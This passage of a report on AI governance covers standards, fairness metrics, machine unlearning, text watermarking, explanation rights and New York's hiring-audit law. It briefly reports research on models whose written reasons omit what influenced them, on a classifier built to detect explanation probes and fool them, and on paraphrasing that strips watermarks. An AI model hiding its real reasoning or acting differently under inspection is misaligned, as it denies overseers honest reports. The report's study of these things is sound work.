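Companies also use documents from outside the system of harmonised standards. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. The AI Risk Management Framework, released the same year by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

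| Document | Whom it binds | What an outside body can certify | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Nobody; providers can meet Article 17 in another way | The Act requires no outside certificate for hiring software | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | An organisation's management system | No presumption |
| NIST framework | Nobody, unless a contract or another law requires it | Nothing; NIST runs no certification scheme | No presumption |
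| EU code of practice | Developers that choose to sign it | Nothing | Developers can rely on it to show compliance, but get no presumption |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation, not the behaviour of a particular model. The Commission considered accepting the standard for Article 17 of the AI Act but ruled it unsuitable because its purpose and concept of risk differ from the Act's. The Joint Research Centre explains that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects individuals. For example, if rejected job applicants rarely sue, discrimination may be a small risk to the employer but a large one to the applicants.

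Under the NIST framework, the CV-screening provider would identify who could be harmed, measure differences between groups, act on the results and make someone responsible. The provider would choose the measures and limits itself.

Frontier developers have no harmonised standard to follow. As of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models and was pointing developers to the Code of Practice instead. Much of the code consists of process duties. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a report on how to interpret one of its commitments, which requires developers to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, to give the people responsible enough resources, and to promote a healthy risk culture. A developer could do all of this and still misjudge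 whether its model helps novices make a biological weapon.

### Private committees and questions of rights

Critics object to letting private committees decide questions of rights, such as how unequally a hiring system may treat people. In 2021, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, acknowledges that the standardisation system has produced more than 3,600 harmonised standards in three decades, but calls it ill-equipped for newer problems such as the risks of AI to consumers.

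Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, took the matter to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the committee's experts, the clients of any consultants among them, and the minutes and working documents. The group relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and found in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. If these standards are law, the group argued, the process of writing them should be as open as lawmaking.

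The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that the rulings therefore do not cover drafts or minutes. It added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. DIN, for example, charges at least €149.80 for the cybersecurity draft. The Commission also pointed to its own review, the public enquiry, and the power of the European Parliament and national governments to object to a standard after citation.

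The Commission argued that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude companies that sell AI, whose expertise the committee needs. This is a good reason not to ban those companies' employees, but it doesn't justify keeping their affiliations secret, because a committee could publish who employs each expert without excluding anyone.

Secrecy also makes it hard to check the complaint's claim that a few large companies dominate the committee. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. But the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission has no official statistics. An expert counted as independent may also be a consultant with clients in the industry.

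National standards bodies hold the formal votes, but other groups have some influence. The EU funds organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standardisation. The small-business organisation leads the working group on quality and risk management, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness.

The delays have made participation harder. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked the committee to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls this exceptional and temporary, and says that the working groups and the public can still comment. But if the enquiry on a draft is positive, the national bodies skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If a civil society group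 finds a serious gap during the enquiry, the standard might therefore gain legal effect before the gap is fixed.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in an April letter that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Two days later, her office announced a request to the Commission for more openness about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had already proposed a wider reform in October, which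 EUbusiness describes as a way to speed up standardisation and give smaller companies more representation (*EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026).

### Whether certification changes outcomes

Nobody can yet measure the effect of EN 18286, because no provider has to comply with Article 17 until December 2027. Evidence from older schemes is mixed. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Better-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, and matching adopters with similar companies only partly corrects for this.

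Certificates can attract untrustworthy companies. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was easy to get and most useful to sites that had reason to worry about their reputation.

An assessment of procedures can miss a dangerous product, as it did with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. The company filled them with industrial silicone while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected the business records or had the implants tested. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. A laboratory test of implants taken from hospitals might have exposed it years earlier.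 The equivalent test for the CV screener would be to run it on applications the provider did not choose.

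## Where legal requirements and technical measures differ

An auditor who runs the CV screener on fresh applications gets rates for each group, but no specification states which rates would make the system lawful. There are similar gaps between methods for removing data from a model and the right to erasure, between watermarks and the duty to mark AI-generated content, and between software that produces explanations and the right to an explanation.

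### Discrimination law and measures of fairness

EU law prohibits direct and indirect discrimination. An employer discriminates directly by treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. It discriminates indirectly by applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A court therefore weighs the employer's reasons, which a fairness test doesn't measure because it only computes rates.

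There are several rates to choose from, and they conflict. Suppose an auditor somehow knows which applicants would do the job well. Four quantities then describe how the screener treats a group:

- the base rate, *p*: the share of the group's applicants who are suitable
- precision, or PPV: the share of recommended applicants who are suitable
- the true-positive rate, TPR: the share of suitable applicants whom the system recommends
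- the false-positive rate, FPR: the share of unsuitable applicants whom the system recommends

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a single equation links them:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The table applies it to two groups of 1,000 applicants, with precision and the true-positive rate both at 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
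| True-positive rate | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Precision | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Share of all applicants recommended | 50% | 20% |

Suitable applicants from both groups are equally likely to get an interview, and recommendations are equally reliable for both. But unsuitable applicants from group A are four times as likely to get an interview as those from group B, and the impact ratio is 0.4, half of what the four-fifths rule requires. Raising group B's false-positive rate to 20% at the same true-positive rate would mean recommending 160 of the group's unsuitable applicants, which would reduce precision for that group to 50%.

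Better software cannot remove this conflict, because it follows from arithmetic. The rates can all be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or the system makes no mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a constructed example with base rates of 50% and 30%. With one threshold for everyone, the false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the system misses 28.2% of suitable people in the first group and 52.6% in the second. Lowering the second group's threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 makes both error rates almost equal, but precision in that group falls from 68.5% to about 54%. Two people with the same score can also get different results because of their group, which a court might treat as direct discrimination.

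Equal rates can also be misleading. If 1,500 clearly unsuitable people from group A applied and the system rejected them all, the group's false-positive rate would fall from 20% to 5%, even though nobody else's result had changed. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this point about decisions to detain defendants and concludes that the false-positive rate is a poor guide to a group's well-being.

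*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, argues that developers cannot program the EU's legal test for discrimination into a system, because courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage has to be and what evidence is enough. The paper proposes a statistic to help judges, called conditional demographic disparity. It shows whether a group makes up a larger share of rejected applicants than of accepted ones when applicants are sorted by a relevant factor, such as the job they applied for. For example, women might make up 60% of rejected applicants and 40% of accepted ones overall, but the same share of both for each job, because more of them applied for the most competitive jobs.

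One reply is that judging each case in context comes too late for software that ranks thousands of people before any court hears a complaint. A fixed threshold could trigger an investigation without deciding its outcome, much as American regulators use the four-fifths rule. This reply is convincing for monitoring, but the final judgment would still be made case by case, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue it should be.

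Another reply is that context matters less when algorithmic bias is direct discrimination, which an employer usually cannot justify by pointing to a business aim. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, argues that some algorithmic bias falls into this category. That would help a woman whose CV lost points for mentioning a women's sports club, but it would help older applicants less, because EU law allows employers to justify even direct age discrimination in some circumstances.

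The proposed statistic also requires judging which factors are relevant. Sorting applicants by years of management experience could make a disparity disappear, but if employers had unfairly refused to promote women, the sorting would hide the effect of that discrimination.

Measuring the rates for each group requires knowing who belongs to it. The invented model card has no results by ethnic origin or disability, partly because EU law restricts the use of such sensitive data. Until July 2026, the AI Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using this data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's 2026 amendment extends that legal basis to employers that use high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. They may use the data only if no alternative, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would work, and must delete it once they have corrected the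 bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. They also must not share it with other parties, which could make it difficult to involve an outside auditor. The extension creates no duty to look for bias, so an employer can choose not to use the data.

### Erasing personal data from a model

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can require a company to erase their personal data, with some exceptions. The CV-screening provider can easily delete a former applicant's CV from its files. But if that CV was among the 400,000 in the training data, it also had a small effect on the model's weights, and nobody can identify which weights hold it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that whether Article 17 covers trained models is still disputed.

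Machine unlearning originally meant removing the effect of chosen training data from a model. There are three main ways to do this:

- **Retraining.** The developer deletes the data and trains a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the "gold standard", but for a large model it is often prohibitively expensive.
- **Structural removal.** The developer plans for deletion in advance. For example, it could split the 400,000 applications into 20 parts, train a small model on each and average their scores. Erasing one CV would then mean retraining one model in 20, with the same guarantee as starting again.
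- **Approximate removal.** The developer adjusts the existing weights so that the model resembles one that never saw the data. A proof may show how close the two are, but only under assumptions that may not hold in practice.

Most of these methods were designed for systems that sort inputs into fixed categories. A developer cannot apply structural removal to a model already trained in the ordinary way. Both shortcuts still need a great deal of computing at the scale of today's language models.

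For generative AI, "unlearning" has also come to mean suppression, which makes a model less likely to produce certain content. A developer can train the model further to avoid a subject, or add a filter that blocks some of its answers.

Researchers test removal by comparing the model with one retrained without the data, although two training runs on identical data can produce different models. They can also use a membership inference attack to try to work out from the model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. To test suppression, they usually ask the model about the unwanted content before and after the change. In safety research, this often means a multiple-choice test on biological, chemical and computer security risks. A model that fails the test may still contain the knowledge and output it in response to a different prompt.

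Bogen and colleagues argue that policymakers expect unlearning to work like deleting an entry from a database, but that removal and suppression each provide only part of this. A filter that blocks the former applicant's name does not change the weights, and its operator has to keep the name to recognise it. Removal, on the other hand, may not prevent the output. A model trained without someone's phone number may still produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. The image model CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed pictures, but it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures are personal photographs that show the character.

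A model can also reveal facts that were never in its training data. Given someone's address and age, it might correctly infer an illness from what it learned about similar people. Erasing that person's records would not prevent this. Unlearning may also damage knowledge that nobody meant to remove, and it cannot control what people do with the answers a model still gives.

How much this matters depends on why someone wants the data erased. If the former applicant objects to the provider using the CV without consent, retraining the model without the CV may be a complete remedy, even if the scores barely change. The provider could collect such requests and retrain its fine-tuned model every few months, although the GDPR normally gives it one month to respond to each. It cannot retrain the underlying language model, which belongs to another company. If the applicant is worried about what a chatbot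 tells strangers, suppression is more useful, and there is some legal precedent for accepting it. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain search results from its European sites, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

Researchers can look for more efficient ways to remove a person's data and to find every copy of it in a huge collection. But they can't determine through technical research whether a request to erase someone's photographs covers family pictures, or a stranger's picture with that person in the background.

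### Marking AI-generated text

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with four more months for systems already on the market. Text is the hardest case because people can copy the words without any attached information, so the mark has to be in the choice of words.

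A common method marks the tokens, or pieces of text, as the model produces them.

1. Before each token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. It slightly raises the probability of every green token. The text still reads normally, but more than half of its tokens are green.
3. A detector with the same key repeats the divisions and counts the green tokens.

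If *G* of a text's *T* tokens are green, the detector computes

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2)/√(*T*/4),

which measures how far the count is above what chance would produce. With 140 green tokens out of 200, *z* is about 5.7. Unmarked text should exceed a threshold of 4 only about once in 30,000 cases, so the detector reports a watermark. A 50-token text with the same share of green tokens has a *z* of only 2.8, and the detector misses it.

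Paraphrasing weakens the mark because replacing a token can change both its colour and the next token's. Suppose a paraphrase of the 200-token text leaves only 80 tokens unchanged and preceded by the same token. About 56 of those are still green, and about 60 of the other 120 are green by chance. The total of 116 gives a *z* of 2.3, well below the threshold.

Semantic watermarks are designed to survive rewording by marking the meaning of sentences. *SemField* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) drafts 64 versions of each sentence and converts each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then picks the version that moves the document furthest in a secret direction. Much of the signal remains after rewording because the new sentence has a similar meaning, but drafting 64 versions takes far more computing than drafting one.

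Gumma and colleagues compared 14 watermarks on texts that continued news articles. The table shows how many watermarked texts the detectors found when they wrongly flagged 1% of texts without a watermark. Each range covers the results for two small language models.

| Watermark | Unedited | Reworded sentence by sentence | Rewritten in full by another AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.6–99.8% | 72.4–80.4% | 4.2–10.6% |
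| SynthID, Google's method | 99.8–100% | 53.8–59.2% | 7.8–11.2% |
| SAMARK, semantic | 86.2–90.2% | 81.9–86.8% | 60.2–67.2% |
| SemField with either direction allowed, semantic | 99.6–99.8% | 94.6% | 69.2–76.0% |

They were testing their own method against its rivals, but their finding that token-based watermarks are weak is consistent with other results. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested another watermark. After paraphrasing, that watermark's detector identified 34.9% of texts from one model and 57.0% from another.

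Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, got much worse results. Their detectors missed 70% to 83% of marked texts before any editing, and paraphrasing removed nearly every mark the detectors had found. They had only 30 original texts per method, and for two of the three methods they used the stricter threshold of 4, which probably explains part of the difference. A stricter threshold does reduce false positives, however. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100.

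Anthropic warns that Claude's watermark can appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread or translated, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Article 50(2) exempts standard editing from the marking duty, but a detector that finds the watermark cannot distinguish an essay Claude wrote from one whose punctuation it corrected. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also switch off a watermark that the software adds while generating text.

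The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) accepts many of these limits. Images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs normally need two layers of marking: digitally signed information attached to the file, and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. The code acknowledges that the watermark may be less reliable on shorter passages than on very long ones. To compensate, providers may restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Anthropic restricts access to its detector but plans to widen access.

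Providers that sign the code must test their marks against paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attacks. The code requires low error rates but does not specify a figure, and providers may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A provider could therefore report excellent results on long, unedited text and much weaker results on rewritten text, and argue that nothing better was feasible. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have nonetheless judged the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

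Semantic watermarks are evidence that research can make marks much harder to remove, but research cannot determine how much rewriting turns an AI's text into a person's own, or how many honest writers' work a detector should be allowed to flag wrongly.

### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit too low. The GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the customer asked for it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the dispute in February 2025.

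*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its ruling, says that a company that automates credit assessment must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how, and to challenge the decision. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, and the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that a detailed description of every step is not enough either. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

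The same right could cover the CV screener even if a recruiter formally makes the decision. In 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score.

The Court suggested telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. For an applicant who scored 64 when the threshold was 70, software would try altered versions of the CV until it found a small change that raised the score to 70. One advantage is that running the model on the altered CV shows whether the explanation is true.

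But an employer may have several true statements to choose from. Suppose the applicant would have reached 70 with two more years' experience, with a management qualification, or without a graduation date of 1990. The employer could truthfully mention only the experience and hide the effect of the graduation date, which is the fact most useful for a discrimination claim. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring employers to test changes linked to protected characteristics and disclose any that alter the result.

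Other methods try to show how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The widely used method LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula is an approximation, so it may not describe what the model did. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that a company could exploit this. They built a classifier that decided real cases by race but recognised the artificial copies and judged them by a harmless factor, so the explanations often pointed to that factor.

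A language model can write out its reasons, but they may not be the real ones. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models can also leave out what influenced them, as Claude did in the experiments where users' identities changed its answers.

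None of these methods reliably describes the principles "actually applied". A company can avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read, such as a credit scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on such models, which are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consists of well-defined facts. This approach works well for credit scoring but is harder to apply to software that reads free-form CVs, where a simpler model might miss relevant experience that an applicant described in unusual words.

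### Engineering problems and value judgments

Someone has to set a watermark detector's threshold and decide how a CV screener balances different kinds of error. If no legislature, court or regulator makes these choices, whoever configures the software does. The table separates these choices from problems that further research could solve or reduce.

| Legal requirement | Engineering problems | Value judgments |
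|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Predict suitability more accurately; measure bias without exposing sensitive data | Which errors to equalise; how large a difference to tolerate; which business reasons justify it |
| Erasure | Find and remove one person's data from a large model at a reasonable cost | What counts as that person's data; when suppression is enough |
| Marking | Make marks survive rewriting; let one detector read several providers' marks | How many false accusations to accept; when an edited text stops being AI-generated |
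| Explanation | Produce explanations that match the model's computation | Which true explanation a person should receive; how much accuracy to give up for a model that people can read |

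## Auditors, regulators and the power to enforce

A researcher who finds that the CV screener marks down older applicants usually can't fix the screener. Other people need a reason to believe the finding, an official has to understand it, and an authority has to be able to order the employer or the provider to act. New York City has tried to set up such a process for hiring software since July 2023, and researchers and state auditors have studied the results closely.

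### New York City's Local Law 144

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the law's main duties. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

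Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool recommends Black applicants half as often as white applicants complies by publishing the figures and notifying candidates, although the employer may be breaking other laws. The audit also leaves out age, so the CV screener could produce reassuring figures even though it gives older applicants low scores.

The duties fall on employers because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere. But the software company usually holds the model and its training data, so an auditor hired by the employer may not be able to examine either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

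### How employers decide whether the law applies

The rules cover a tool only if the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies on the tool's score or ranking alone
- gives the score more weight than any other single factor
- uses the score to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's opinion

Suppose two employers buy the same CV screener. One rejects everyone who scores below 70, so it needs an audit. The other weights the score at 30%, a skills test at 35% and a recruiter's rating at 35%, so it doesn't need one. Nobody outside the second company can see those weights. If its recruiters look at the score before they rate the CV, the score may also affect their ratings and so have far more influence than its 30% weight.

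For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have had no such tool or decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have sent the notice by email or put the audit somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no visible audit or notice is breaking the law.

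Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and plaintiffs can use a published audit with bad results as evidence.

### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, 116 in all. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. Employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and the city kept no public collection of audits.

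Three quarters of the audit reports used data from real applicants, often pooled from several employers. Readers could rarely tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer that published the audit. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real applicants. In one case, the scores came from a random number generator, so the audit revealed nothing about how the tool treats applicants.

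Missing data was a more common problem, because many applicants do not state their sex or ethnic origin. Suppose a tool selects 40 of the 100 applicants known to be Hispanic, and the most successful group has a selection rate of 45%. The impact ratio is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. Now add 50 applicants of unknown ethnic origin. If *s* is the number selected from a group of *n* known members, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

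*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

Here the group's rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. If the other group's rate stays the same, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits, and 70% of them extended below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group, and when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

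Even with the ratios taken as reported, 53% of the audits contained at least one below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios.

### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

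The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It had chosen companies that researchers already knew had published audits, so the review could not have exposed an employer that had published nothing.

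The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including more technical help and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Its appeal to a lack of evidence is unconvincing, because it had barely looked for violations and applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists.

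The city has since given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and counts algorithmic decisions among his early priorities. The department can subpoena documents, so it could check the weights an employer claims to use. But an employer could still choose weights that keep it outside the law's scope.

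### Newer rules on auditing AI

The table compares Local Law 144 with newer state laws and a voluntary agreement between the White House and six companies.

| Rule | Duty | Who may audit | Who sees the results | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers get an annual bias audit of hiring tools | An independent auditor with no financial stake in the company or the outcome | The public sees a summary | $500–$1,500 per violation per day | In force since July 2023 |
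| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it | No audit required | The public sees the framework | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | The state creates a scheme for approving auditors; companies need not use one | Approved bodies with suitable expertise and independence | The state gets annual reports on auditors' methods | An auditor can lose its approval | Signed September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 |
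| California AB 1405 | AI auditors join a state register | Registered auditors | The law creates a register of auditors; it does not itself order audits | Unregistered auditors may not offer or perform audits | Signed September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers get an annual audit | A qualified third party with no financial interest in the developer | State officials; the public sees a summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Signed July 2026; audits from January 2028 |
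| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission studies licensing for auditors | Not yet decided | The legislature gets recommendations | None | Enacted 2026; a licensing bill could follow in 2027 |
| White House commitments | Six companies hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | An "independent external auditor" | A committee of each company's board | None | Voluntary; signed September 2026 |

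Illinois is the only one of these states to require audits of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. According to a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own safety framework. An auditor can therefore identify broken commitments, but a developer that commits to less will find the audit easier to pass. Developers have already weakened many of their commitments in successive versions of their frameworks. The maximum fine is also small, at 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and far less for the largest.

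California's laws concern the auditors. SB 813 does not require companies to undergo an audit to develop or use AI, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page. It does give them a modest incentive, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm must treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. AB 1405 adds standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering. A ban on unregistered audits needs a narrow definition of an audit, or it could stop academics and journalists from publishing tests that no company asked for.

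The White House agreement is the fastest of these measures and the weakest. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed it in September, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", and its text acknowledges that laws may follow. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December. The companies will hire their auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until the end of January, so at first the auditors may have little to measure the companies against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

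### Who pays the auditor

In nearly all these arrangements, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. SB 813 lets auditors accept payment at market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result. An auditor may still want to please the company so that it is hired again next year. There are only a few frontier developers, so a specialist auditor that lost one as a client would lose a large share of its market.

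Even an auditor that charges no fee may need resources from the company it audits. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, as Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A public fund could have paid for the computing. Avoiding a related model would have been harder, because OpenAI would probably have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records.

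The best evidence on how payment affects auditors' reports comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and those auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

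The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to payment. It also involved readings that a second inspector could repeat. A state could easily copy the arrangement for the CV screener by charging every provider a fee, assigning auditors at random and having another team rerun some of the tests. But two honest auditors may disagree about a frontier developer's safety framework.

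### Access, legal risk and scarce expertise

Paying auditors from a public fund would not give them access to the company. METR and the other assessors now inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there by permission, which the companies can withdraw. The Illinois law is stronger because it includes requirements on access, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

Researchers who test a public product without permission may face legal trouble. In 2016, a group of academics and journalists sued the US government because they feared prosecution for testing websites for discrimination. Some wanted to create profiles for fake job seekers, which would break the sites' terms of use. In 2020, a federal judge ruled that breaking such terms is not in itself a crime under the main US law on computer misuse. A company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. In 2021, Facebook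 disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform.

A safe harbour would protect researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as respecting privacy and giving the company time to fix a dangerous flaw. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends targeted protection that does not excuse careless work. A statute would be better than a promise from each company, because a company could withdraw its promise from researchers whose findings embarrassed it.

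Employers might also want a safe harbour. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish audits under local laws. Complete immunity would encourage publication but leave rejected applicants without a remedy. A fairer arrangement might reduce penalties for employers that publish a bad result and promptly correct the fault, while still letting applicants claim compensation.

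Regulators also compete with companies for a small number of experts. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026 to advise on its AI Act. In the United States, *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, notes that by the time it appeared, one of its writers had joined the state agency that receives incident reports, another had joined Anthropic, and an adviser had joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but an auditor who expects to apply for a job at a developer next year has a reason to be lenient with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction.

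### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

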